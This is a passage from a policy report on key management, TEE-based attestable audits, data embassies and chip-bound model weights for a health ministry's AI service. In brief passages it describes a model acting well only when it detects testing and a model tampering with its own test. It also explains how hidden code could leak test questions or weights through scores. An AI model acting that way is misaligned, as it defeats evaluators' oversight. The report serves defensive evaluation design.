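In the 2026 pilot, only the participants could check the evidence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a model's later users can check the evidence too.

Here it is clear who holds the keys. As in key release, the TEE creates a temporary key pair, and the private key never leaves it. The developer uses the public key to send its encrypted model, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted test program and questions, so neither can decrypt what the other uploads. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where a malicious program can't interfere with the rest of the system. It then publishes a signed record in a public log. When someone uses the model later, a TEE signs a second record:

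```
test record   = Sign(fingerprint of model,
                     fingerprint of test program,
                     fingerprint of questions,
                     score)

answer record = Sign(fingerprint of model,
                     user's prompt, model's answer,
                     score)
```

The fingerprints don't reveal the weights or the questions, but they stop either side from changing them unnoticed. If the auditor replaced its questions with easier ones, the new fingerprint wouldn't match the published record.

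Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE that runs on ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with eight billion parameters, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, using 500 prompts for each. They had to quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, to fit it into memory.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
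|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised model in a TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Quantised model, 4 cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Full model on an ordinary GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues' summary says an audit costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure compares the GPU with a processor that has no TEE. With the TEE included, their prices give about 48 times.

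One estimate is that a version with protected GPUs would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, while NVIDIA puts the added cost at under 5%. The 2026 pilot used a protected GPU and could have shown which estimate is closer, but unfortunately there is no measurement of the added cost.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that users can rely on whichever maker they trust. This would make a false score harder to pass off as real, but each extra TEE would be another place where someone could steal the weights and the questions.

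### What the approved result can give away

However well the keys are managed, the result has to leave the TEE, and a dishonest program can hide information in it. A score between 0.0 and 100.0 has 1,001 possible values, which is enough to carry about 10 bits:

```
weights:   8 billion × 4 bits   = 32 billion bits
           32 billion / 10      = 3.2 billion scores

question:  200 characters × 8   = 1,600 bits
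           1,600 / 10           = 160 scores
```

A test program would need over three billion runs to leak a small model's weights through its score. The test questions are less safe, because a dishonest developer's program could choose which answers to get wrong so that the score encoded part of a question. After 160 runs, the developer would have the whole question. If each run reported separate scores for 20 topics, eight runs would be enough. The ministry should therefore limit how often the developer can repeat the test and how detailed the reported scores are.

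AVERI needed the full answers for grading, and full answers carry far more than 10 bits, so it matters who receives them. If only the evaluator does, nothing leaks when the developer's hidden code copies a question into the answers. But a test program could also fill the answers with pieces of the developer's weights, so the developer has to read that program before approving it and should cap the size of the output.

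A model's genuine outputs can also reveal secrets. Evaluators like to see the probability of each possible next word because it lets them get reliable results from fewer runs. But researchers have used these probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could deal with this risk. Schnabl and colleagues list model theft through ordinary prompts as a gap in their own design.

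The evaluator's report can also reveal test questions. A developer can't easily fix a failure without seeing an example, but any question disclosed as an example can't be reused. The ministry could set aside a few questions to disclose, or describe the failures in general terms. MLCommons keeps reserve sets so that it can replace exposed questions.

Two reviewers can approve unsound code if both miss the same mistake. Trask and colleagues give the example of a TEE with a remote-login service left running, which would let an administrator change the software after the TEE had produced its signed evidence. A fingerprint taken at the start doesn't reveal later changes unless something keeps checking the software. This casts doubt on their speculation that if an advanced model tampered with its own test, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. The ministry should ask what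 does this ongoing checking.

### Is the tested model the one that patients get?

A developer could submit a cautious model for the test and give the ministry's hospitals a more helpful but less careful one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that commercial usefulness and good test results can conflict, so developers have a reason to swap models. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which needn't reveal anything about the model. But an identifier is only as reliable as whoever assigns it. A fingerprint of the weights is better evidence, and in Schnabl and colleagues' design the TEE won't run a model whose fingerprint differs from the one in the test record.

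Trask and colleagues don't describe any check for the 2026 pilot that the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite offered through Google's ordinary service is the model AVERI tested. People who use that service have to trust Google that it is.

A deployed model can also behave differently from the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a quantised model and deploy the full one, with signed evidence that the quantised model came from the full one. This evidence doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In their prototype, the two versions' scores on the knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. Even models with identical weights can behave differently if the developer changes the standing instructions, the safety filters or the way the program chooses each word.

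A model could pass a fingerprint check and still behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars would have passed such a check, because the cars tested ran the same software as the cars on the road, and that software detected emissions tests. Keeping the questions secret helps because the developer can't train the model to recognise them. The ministry could also make them harder to spot by writing them in the style of real doctors' notes.

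The ministry can enforce the match with the key to its patient records. Policy B, its key-release policy, so far identifies the program in the TEE but not the weights, which the program loads separately. The developer could therefore pass the test with one model and load another, and the ministry's service would still release the key. Two more lines would prevent this:

```
Added to POLICY B:
  model_fingerprint = value in the signed test record
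  model_settings    = values used in the test
```

The program would have to compute the fingerprint after decrypting the weights and include it in the evidence it sends to the ministry. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so the fine-tuned model would need its own test before it could receive any records. The developer will have read the report on the first test by then, so the ministry should save some of its 2,000 questions for the second.

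## What can key control do in agreements between states?

The ministry's contract with the hosting company doesn't bind the host country's government. Police there could search the data centre, and a court could order the company to hand over its disks. The ministry's government can try to rule this out with a treaty, or by choosing a country whose law protects foreign data. A data embassy stores one state's data in another country under this kind of legal protection. A digital embassy may also run live public services or AI models. In both cases the host government promises not to look at the data, and encryption limits what it could read if it broke the promise.

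### What the host countries promise

Cyberattacks in 2007 took down 58 Estonian websites, including those of the government and several banks, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The attacks strengthened the case for keeping a copy of the state's systems abroad. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, and a data centre in Luxembourg has hosted an extension of Estonia's government cloud since 2018.

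The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text. Luxembourg officials may not enter Estonia's server room without approval from Estonia's representative, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Its data count as state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may also use "any code and encryption" in its official communications.

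The agreement doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Estonia keeps authority over its data, including encryption and access. That probably means no outsider can decrypt the data without Estonia's consent, but it doesn't establish where the keys are or whether a contractor runs the devices that store them.

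The memorandum attached to the bill explains that Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations doesn't apply to it, although Estonia's chief information officer told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction" and the Luxembourg government's website calls such data centres sovereign territory. The agreement gives no immunity to individuals. Luxembourg's police could therefore question an engineer who knew a password, whereas an HSM that Estonia had installed there would probably share the equipment's immunity, so a cautious state would leave no usable key with local staff.

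Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. Monaco covers only about two square kilometres, so it has no room for a second data centre at a safe distance from the first. Luxembourg now hosts a duplicate of Monaco's state cloud, called a "digital twin". Digitalisation World's *Government of Monaco adopts a VMware Sovereign Cloud* reports that the cloud in Monaco uses software from VMware, an American supplier. Neither account covers who holds the keys.

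Bahrain passed a general law in 2018 instead of negotiating a treaty with each guest country. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), the law lets foreign countries apply their own laws to designated cloud environments in Bahrain, subject to case-by-case approval. A guest country can set this up faster than a treaty. But a country can usually amend its own law alone, whereas Luxembourg needs Estonia's consent to change their agreement and must give 24 months' notice to end it.

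Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It would create three kinds of hub, and each raises a different question about keys:

| Hub | What the draft provides | What a guest would need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A dedicated environment under the guest country's laws alone | May the guest install its own HSM? |
| Extended | An area where an operator or its users may run work under the guest country's law | Does the operator hold any keys? |
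| Virtual | A shared environment where foreign work runs under the foreign state's authority | What separates the guest's keys and memory from other customers'? |

The World Economic Forum's descriptions of the Bahraini law and the Saudi draft cover jurisdiction and approvals but not who holds the keys. The Forum describes the newer arrangements as offering computing for non-sensitive data. Patient records are sensitive, so the ministry would need written confirmation that the protection covered them.

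### A foreign order to the cloud company

A data embassy restrains the host country, but the cloud company that runs the machines may be subject to another government's laws. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known example. It followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to US prosecutors. Under the Act, a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors still need a warrant or other valid legal process. In some cases a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer.

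The Act doesn't create a new power to make providers decrypt data, so a company that has only ciphertext and no way to get the key can hand over only ciphertext. If the company holds the key, or its systems can use it on request, prosecutors have a much better chance of getting readable data. Luxembourg's promises to Estonia wouldn't help, because a US court would send its order to the company's American parent without asking anyone in Luxembourg for access.

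In October 2026, Microsoft announced several changes for customers worried about control of their data. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that external key management is now generally available for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Customers can keep their top-level keys on hardware they own or with a trusted third party. One analyst quoted in the article links the demand to stricter rules, rising tension between countries and the growth of AI. The analyst also mentions a proposed European law that would limit the use of US cloud companies for sensitive government data.

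Azure customers could already keep keys in a dedicated HSM inside Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, written before the general release, says Microsoft's staff can't read those keys even with physical access. It recommends external key management only to customers whose regulations or contracts require it, and describes it as a way to comply with rules rather than to improve security.

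That advice suits most companies but is less convincing for a state that regards Microsoft's home government as a threat. The existing service handles requests and access control partly inside Intel SGX, one of the TEEs that researchers broke with physical attacks in 2025 and 2026. Someone who broke SGX in Microsoft's building might be able to use a key without extracting it from the HSM. A state with its own HSM elsewhere can at least see each request and disconnect the device to stop Azure from using the key.

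External key management protects only stored data. As with AWS's external key store, the cloud company's systems can read a file whenever the customer's HSM unwraps the file's data key. A US order served during normal operation could therefore yield plaintext. The state could prevent further access by disconnecting its HSM, but only if it found out about the order in time.

Another change makes access by Microsoft's engineers harder to hide. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that a European partner will oversee engineers' remote logins to the live systems of customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A separate tool will keep tamper-evident records of this access. The partner will observe the logins but won't hold a share of the key. Its oversight could be valuable if it promptly reports unusual logins,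 but customers should ask whether it can also block them.

Microsoft also offers software that runs AI models entirely offline on a customer's own hardware. This protects data from the CLOUD Act more completely, since Microsoft would have neither the data nor a connection to the machine. It doesn't help a state that can't afford the hardware. Some states can buy servers but lack the land or electricity for them, and they could install offline servers in a treaty-protected room abroad. Estonia already owns the equipment in its room in Luxembourg.

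#### Keys at home and machines abroad

Distance complicates the plan to keep keys at home. Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, documentation from a company that makes HSMs, warns that Azure gives up on a request if the answer takes longer than 250 milliseconds. It recommends putting the HSM near the Azure data centre. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so over a distance of 10,000 kilometres:

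```
one round trip:     2 × 10,000 / 200,000  = 0.1 s = 100 ms
three round trips:  3 × 100 ms            = 300 ms
```

An existing connection needs one round trip and would usually be fast enough, but a new one may need three, which would be too slow even without the HSM's processing time. Estonia and Luxembourg are close enough to avoid this problem. A European ministry using machines in the Gulf might have to place its HSM in the region, perhaps inside its country's ordinary embassy, where diplomatic law protects it from a search.

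### Should anyone outside the state hold a key?

The World Economic Forum's framework calls for "permission to use end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys". End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt the data. An intermediary key would also let a third party decrypt it, such as the cloud company or an escrow agent. Because the framework words this as a permission, a host that followed it couldn't insist on an escrow agent, but a guest could still choose to have one.

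The Tony Blair Institute takes a stricter position, though its wording varies. Its summary lists cryptographic controls among the functions that a state can't delegate to a host state or provider, which would still allow delegation to a neutral third party. A later passage says these controls must remain "under direct national authority at all times". On a strict reading, that rules out any co-holder whose consent the state needs, because the state could no longer open its own records when it chose.

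The strict rule makes sense because an outside co-holder may receive a court order, yield to pressure from a larger country or stop responding. This might disrupt a company for a week, but a state could lose access to its land registry or its list of citizens during a war.

The same war is also the best argument against keeping every key in the home country. A state sets up a data embassy in case it loses its own data centres. The Tony Blair Institute cites missile attacks on government data centres in Ukraine and a fire at one in South Korea that destroyed a significant amount of data. If Estonia kept its only keys in one building in Tallinn and that building burned down, the copy of its data in Luxembourg would be permanently unreadable.

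Something therefore has to be outside the country, but a foreign trustee needn't hold it. A state could split its top-level key among its own offices under a 3-of-6 rule, with two shares in the capital and one in each of four ordinary embassies:

| Event | Shares available to the state | Shares an enemy has | Can the enemy decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 6 | 0 | No |
| Fire destroys the capital's shares | 4 | 0 | No |
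| Enemy captures the capital's shares | 4 | 2 | No |
| Enemy also obtains one embassy's share | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Diplomatic couriers could carry the key shares to a state's embassies. For a state with enough reliable embassies, this looks better than hiring a trustee, because local courts can't order a search of an embassy. If the capital fell, the embassies would have to refresh their shares so that one disloyal diplomat couldn't give the enemy the last share it needed.

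A neutral trustee with a necessary key share could keep a state's records from an occupier, but it could also lock out the lawful government by mistake or under pressure. If two rival governments both claimed to represent the state, the trustee would have to choose between them. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia deals with part of this problem. If it ends and Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives and hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. In an occupation, that could force Luxembourg to choose between a government in exile and one installed by the occupier. Few states would want a commercial custodian to make that decision.

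When a secret belongs to more than one party, "direct national authority" doesn't settle who should hold the key. For example, two countries might train a medical model on both of their patients' records. A neutral co-holder could stop either country from taking the model, and an escrow agent could keep it usable if one withdrew. The ministry and the developer are in the same position with their fine-tuned weights, although only the ministry is part of a state.

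A state should be able to decrypt its own records without any outsider's consent. Outsiders could still hold recovery shares, as long as they never had enough between them to decrypt. The ministry can be less strict about the copy in the foreign data centre because it has the original records at home. A trustee that refused to cooperate could stop the AI service, but it couldn't deprive the hospitals of their records.

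### What remains in foreign hands

Nighat (2026) argues in *Data embassies* that such embassies don't provide the promised sovereignty. Even Estonia's model relied on Microsoft to make it technically viable and on companies such as Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia for the cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's plans depend on agreements with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so guest states would use American chips, cloud platforms and software. Nighat fears that governments will sign a treaty and then stop asking who controls the equipment.

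The objection is right about the dependence, but the risks differ, and key control deals with some of them quite well:

| What could go wrong | What key control can do |
|---|---|
| Host's police copy the disks | Keep the data unreadable |
| A foreign court orders a company to surrender stored data | Keep the data unreadable if the company never has a usable key |
| A supplier sends a malicious software update | Withhold the key until somebody has reviewed the update |
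| The chip maker helps to forge attestation | Very little, although small batches limit the loss |
| The supplier stops providing updates or spare parts | Nothing |
| The host cuts the power or reassigns the machines | Nothing |

Software updates are difficult because refusing one can keep a malicious program away from the ministry's records but may also leave an old flaw unrepaired. A state that can't review the software has the right to refuse an update but no good way to decide when it should. Most governments would probably do better to spend money on competent reviewers than on another key holder.

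#### A key can't make a machine run

In March 2026, drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia. Nighat reports that airports stopped working and a stock market shut. Customers with perfect control of their keys would still have lost service, because key control doesn't protect data centres from physical attack.

A host can also apply pressure without accessing the data. The Tony Blair Institute notes that regulatory delays or compliance checks could affect access or costs during a trade dispute. The host could also give its own companies priority when chips are scarce. Either side can stop an AI service, the guest by withholding the key and the host by switching off the machines, but neither can run it without the other. The host is usually in the stronger position because it can find another customer for its chips while the guest's hospitals wait for service to resume.

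Treaties can partly cover this. Luxembourg must provide the premises in full working condition, and disputes go to a panel of three arbitrators if negotiation fails. Each country has two months to name its arbitrator, and either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill a vacancy only after three months. That timetable is tolerable for a dispute about rent, but too slow for a hospital that has lost its prescribing software and needs another data centre the same day.

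The World Economic Forum suggests time-limited guarantees that rising demand in the host country won't reduce a guest's access. The Tony Blair Institute suggests using several sites, or having countries host each other's systems. Unlike key control, mutual hosting gives each government a reason to keep the other's systems powered.

An AI service is also much harder to back up than records. A second site needs only disks to store an encrypted copy of the ministry's 4 terabytes. To take over the AI service, it also needs suitable accelerator chips, enough electricity and a copy of the developer's weights. The ministry and the developer can prepare the keys in advance by approving machines at the second site, but someone still has to pay for chips that may sit idle for years.

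### Weights that only listed chips can open

A treaty between rival states to limit AI development would use key control to restrain the owner of a model, whereas the ministry uses it to protect its own secret from others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes a proposal to encrypt a model's weights so that only listed chips can decrypt them.

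Suppose two rival states allow a powerful model to run only on 10,000 chips in data centres that both can inspect. Each chip has a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key. One way to build the scheme uses the same kind of wrapping as the ministry's records:

```
C        = Encrypt(D, weights)
D_1      = Wrap(public key of chip 1, D)
D_2      = Wrap(public key of chip 2, D)
...
D_10,000 = Wrap(public key of chip 10,000, D)
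```

A listed chip unwraps the data key, D, and decrypts the weights internally. A chip in a secret data centre could receive the same file but could not decrypt it, because it could not unwrap any copy of D. Limiting the number of listed chips would limit how many copies of the model could run at once, and inspectors could compare the list with the chips they found.

The scheme wouldn't control what people asked the model to do. It also wouldn't prevent a state from training another model on unlisted chips, so the treaty would need other ways to find those chips.

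A state that trains a model on ordinary machines can defeat the scheme most easily by saving a copy of the weights before encrypting them. That copy will run on any suitable chip, and the other state may never learn of it. To prevent this, the training hardware would have to encrypt the weights before anyone could read them, under a key that neither state could use alone. Graphcore and Microsoft Research's 2022 design does roughly this for parties that train a model together. Rival states would also have to agree to the procedure before training, so it could not be used for models that already exist.

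An extracted chip key is just as damaging. If one chip's private key leaks, its holder can unwrap D and decrypt the whole model. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking its key in a year, independently of the others:

```
chance that at least one key leaks = 1 - 0.9999^10,000 = 63%
```

The probability is invented, but it shows why a long list is dangerous. Large models usually run across several chips, so the developer could encrypt each part separately and let each chip open only its own part. A thief would then need keys from several chips. This would be an obstacle for an outsider with access to one chip, but a state that has all the chips in its own buildings could repeat the attack on each of them.

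After a leak, it's too late to remove the chip from the list or encrypt the weights again, because the thief already has D and the old copy. A treaty could include penalties for a violation, but the other state would still have the weights.

Chip-bound encryption is more promising when the owner wants it to work. Two rival states might both fear that criminals or a third country will steal their models. They could agree that each will bind its own weights to chips in guarded buildings. Neither would have a reason to extract its own keys, so the agreement would protect both from theft without relying on the hardware to stop its owner from extracting them.

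### Dividing a model between two states

Scher and Thiergart also discuss dividing a model so that inference needs both parties. An AI model processes a prompt in many layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. State A could hold the first half of the layers and state B the second half. In this toy version, each half is one line of arithmetic, and the prompt is the number 4:

```
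state A:  3 × 4 + 2   = 14     sends 14 to B
state B:  5 × 14 - 1  = 69     returns 69 to A
```

Neither state can run the whole model alone, so B can count A's requests, limit them or refuse them all. This gives B much finer control than approving a chip once, because B has to cooperate for every word of every answer. But B can't tell from this how A is using the answers. B might be able to reconstruct some of A's prompts from the numbers it receives, which A would object to if the prompts concerned military matters or medical patients.

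A can also use the service to learn about B's half. In the toy model, two unusual requests are enough:

```
A sends 0:  5 × 0 - 1  = -1
A sends 1:  5 × 1 - 1  =  4
difference:              5
```

A now knows both of B's numbers, 5 and −1, and can do B's calculation itself. A real model has billions of weights and much more complicated arithmetic, so finding B's weights this way would take far more requests. But A could record ordinary exchanges and train a substitute for B's half on them. B could reject strange inputs and cap the number of requests, although a cap low enough to prevent copying might make the service useless.

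A plaintext copy defeats this scheme too. Whoever trained the model once had both halves, and a spy could steal the missing one. A state with both halves could run the model in secret while sending B a normal number of requests as a disguise.

Distance would make each answer slower. If the two halves were 8,000 kilometres apart, a signal would need at least 80 milliseconds for the round trip. A model that produces one token at a time could then generate at most about 12 tokens a second in any one conversation, before counting computation time. It could serve many conversations in parallel, so the delay would be inconvenient but tolerable. The states could put both halves in one building to avoid the delay, but the country that owned the building would have physical access to the other's half.

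Divided inference, like any 2-of-2 rule, lets either party stop the model by refusing to take part, and rival states are unusually likely to refuse. Each would expect the other to cut off the model in a crisis, so neither would rely on it for defence or hospitals. The arrangement suits a joint project that both could do without, such as research on a model that they consider too dangerous for either to run alone.

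### How close is the hardware?

Parts of the chip-bound scheme are already available. Processors with TEEs have unique attestation keys, and certificates like Sakurai's could limit key release to particular chips. A developer could now use an ordinary key-release service to build a fairly good version that confines its own weights to a list of servers.

A treaty between rivals needs stronger protection for keys, because the restricted state would own the chips, employ the technicians and have its own laboratories. University researchers have already extracted attestation keys on a hobbyist's budget. A national laboratory could spend far more on attacking a single chip and could destroy hundreds in the attempt. Neither AMD's tamper-resistant silicon nor Graphcore's prototype seems ready to withstand that kind of attack.

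The states would also have to agree on who certifies the chips. A maker could issue a certificate for a private key that it generated on an ordinary computer. The list would then contain a "chip" that existed only in software, and whoever ran the software could copy the weights. Neither a US nor a Chinese company is likely to persuade the other country's government that this could never happen. Inspectors could match each certificate to a physical chip, but they would also need a way to confirm that the key had never existed anywhere else.

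Divided inference needs less new hardware than training, because each state can keep its half of the model on machines it trusts. Training is harder because neither state can be allowed to see the whole model while the chips are producing it. Until hardware can guarantee this even when a government owns the data centre, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspecting data centres and counting chips. Encryption could make theft harder and violations more expensive, but it could not stop a state that already had the plaintext weights from breaking the agreement.

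## What does it take to run these schemes, and what happens when a key is lost or withheld?

The ministry's agreement might last five years, during which people will have to create keys, approve software, replace trustees and answer requests at night. Suppose the ministry and the trustee must both approve each release of the key to the patient records, while the developer alone controls the key to its original weights. The ministry and the developer each hold a share of the key to the fine-tuned weights, and an escrow agent keeps a recovery copy.

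| Stage | Who must act | Record | If one party doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating keys | Every holder, with witnesses | Signed script, device serial numbers, key fingerprints | The project can't start |
| Approving the first software | Ministry, developer, trustee | Source version, fingerprints, each approval | No machine can get all its keys |
| Starting a machine | Host and each key-release service | Attestation evidence, time of release | That machine stays idle, but others keep running |
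| Changing a key | Holders of that key | Old and new key identifiers, files moved | The old key stays in use |
| Replacing a trustee | Ministry, outgoing trustee, successor | Transfer date, test result | The old trustee keeps its veto |
| Investigating an incident | All parties and an outside investigator | Key releases and policy changes | The evidence has gaps |
| Ending the contract | Every holder and the host | Certificates of destruction | Someone may still be able to decrypt |

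### Creating keys before witnesses

A key ceremony is a planned meeting where people follow a written script, in front of witnesses, to create or use an important key. One well-documented example involves the key that signs the root of DNS, the internet's address system, so that computers can detect forged addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the operator to generate these keys at planned ceremonies. Activating the HSM takes three of seven officers, none of them affiliated with the organisations that run the root. Recovering certain backup material takes five of seven share holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists separate roles for the administrator, the people who control the safes, and internal and external witnesses.

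The ministry's ceremony could be much smaller:

1. The holders agree on the script and the witnesses beforehand.
2. A witness checks each HSM's seals and serial number against the delivery papers.
3. The HSMs create the keys and shares.
4. The holders encrypt a sample file and decrypt it again, using the backup shares as well as the main ones.
5. Everyone signs a record that includes the keys' fingerprints and any departure from the script.

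Witnesses can see whether people follow the ceremony's script, but not what happens inside the HSM. A faulty device could still produce a predictable key, so the parties also need an independent laboratory's certificate for the exact model and firmware.

NIST is revising its key-management recommendation, but according to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, the fifth revision, from 2020, is still the one to follow. That revision added advice on keeping an inventory of keys, which the ministry will need whenever it changes a key or investigates a leak. Comments on Barker and Barker's draft of the sixth revision closed in February 2026. Silberg's *Call for comments* (2026) announced a separate NIST draft with new methods for generating key pairs, so the ceremony record should state which method the HSM used.

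NIST's work on threshold schemes is at an earlier stage. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that researchers still define security for threshold decryption differently. They also dispute the common belief that a scheme secure against the largest permitted number of corrupt holders is equally secure against fewer. A contract should therefore name the scheme and the attacks it must resist, because a requirement for "threshold encryption" alone is too vague.

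### Approving software again and again

For the first software image, the developer supplies the program. The ministry and the trustee then check it, and each adds the image's fingerprint to its own key-release policy. This may take weeks, but it happens before any hospital depends on the service.

Updates are the heavier burden because any new processor firmware, GPU driver, operating-system patch or inference program changes the measurements in the attestation evidence. Inference software changes especially fast. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used two successive versions of vLLM, a popular inference program, in tests that lasted several weeks.

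Suppose there are 30 updates a year, and each of three approvers answers within two days 95% of the time. These figures are invented:

```
all three answer in time:  0.95³ = 86%
late updates per year:     30 × 0.14 = about 4
```

If one of those four fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit, the parties have to choose between running a vulnerable program and shutting down the service. They can reduce the number of approvals by combining routine updates into a monthly release. For urgent fixes, each approver should name a deputy and promise an answer within a set time, such as 12 hours.

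The contract also has to specify what happens after the 12 hours. If the old version stops receiving keys, patients' records stay safe but hospitals may lose the service. If the new version can run without the missing approval, an attacker could present malicious code as an urgent fix while the trustee is unavailable. One compromise is to let the new version run for three days with no outside connections except the ministry's gateway. This limits what malicious code could send out, but only if someone other than the host enforces the network rule.

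Microsoft has automated part of this work. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a presentation by Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, describes a build system that registers each update's code measurements in a public ledger and gets a receipt before deployment. Updates no longer wait for a slow signatory, but customers review an update only after it is already handling their data. For patient records, the ministry should probably use such a ledger to speed up its own approval rather than to replace it.

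### What protection costs at start-up

Some of the costs arise only when a machine starts or when a user opens a new session:

| Task | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a group of linked GPUs to a customer | Each new assignment | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Load GPT-OSS-120B into a protected GPU | Each start | 287 seconds with the default loader, 8.4 with a tuned one |
| Check attestation of the processor and GPU | Each new chat | 2 to 6 seconds |

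The times for assigning GPUs and loading the model come from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which tested NVIDIA's B300. The attestation time comes from *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré), which used the older H100 in Microsoft's cloud. These delays don't matter much if machines run for weeks, but they matter more if the host keeps replacing one model with another. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested that pattern on an H100 and found throughput 45 to 70% higher with protection off. The ministry should therefore pay for machines that keep its model loaded.

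Calls to a remote key holder add further delay, but the published figures are limits rather than measurements. AWS recommends a round trip of at most 35 milliseconds to an external key manager. Its requests time out after 250 milliseconds, according to HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations*. Oracle allows half a second to connect and one second for a response before retrying, according to its *How External KMS Works*.

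If the ministry and the trustee each take 35 milliseconds and answer in turn, releasing a key takes 70 milliseconds plus processing time. With one key for all the records, a machine waits for this only once, at start-up. If the records are split into 1,000 separately encrypted batches, reading them all adds about 70 seconds, which is a small delay to accept for limiting a leak.

Staffing is probably the larger cost. Futurex's *Cloud key management* says AWS recommends that the software in front of an external key manager handle 1,800 requests a second. The ministry's AI project would need far less capacity but would still need spare equipment and someone on call.

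### What protection costs on every request

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Benchmark | GPU | Model and conditions | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | Requests take 21% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Requests take 27% longer |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32-billion-parameter model, long prompts | Under 1% longer |
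| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% less output per second |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light load | 1% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34 to 39% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 3% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Each step takes 13% longer |

The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed. The delay comes mainly from moving data and commands between the protected processor and the GPU, and from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

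```
extra time:      185 × 12 µs     = 2.2 ms
predicted step:  4.5 ms + 2.2 ms = 6.7 ms
measured step:                     6.8 ms
```

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling commands and not waiting for each copy to finish. With such changes, Asad and Grunseid cut the speed loss on a single GPU to under 1% in their main test, although it reached 6.5% for one combination of prompt and answer length. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. But each of these fixes changes the program or its settings, so every key holder has to approve it.

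A good engineering team can achieve the low figures, but the ministry shouldn't assume that its host will. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, advise reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first, or three to five more GPUs for a service that needs 20. Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, was off in their tests, so their set-up was less strict than the ministry's would be. Yin and Wang warn that most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

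The key-release check need not slow down answers. *EnclaveX (2026)* added an attestation layer to a protected machine running an eight-billion-parameter model and found no further slowdown during inference.

### Changing keys and trustees

Replacing a key that many others depend on can take more than two years, as the DNS root key shows. The operators created the present key in mid-2024, published it in January 2025 and began using it alone on 11 October 2026, as *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) had described in advance. According to a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry, the change went as planned, although there were reports of some affected systems (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). The operators will revoke the old key in January 2027.

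An earlier attempt produced a key in 2023, but its HSMs had reached the end of their maker's support. The operators retired the key and bought HSMs from another company. The ministry should check that its HSMs will be supported for longer than it needs the keys, including the keys to backups.

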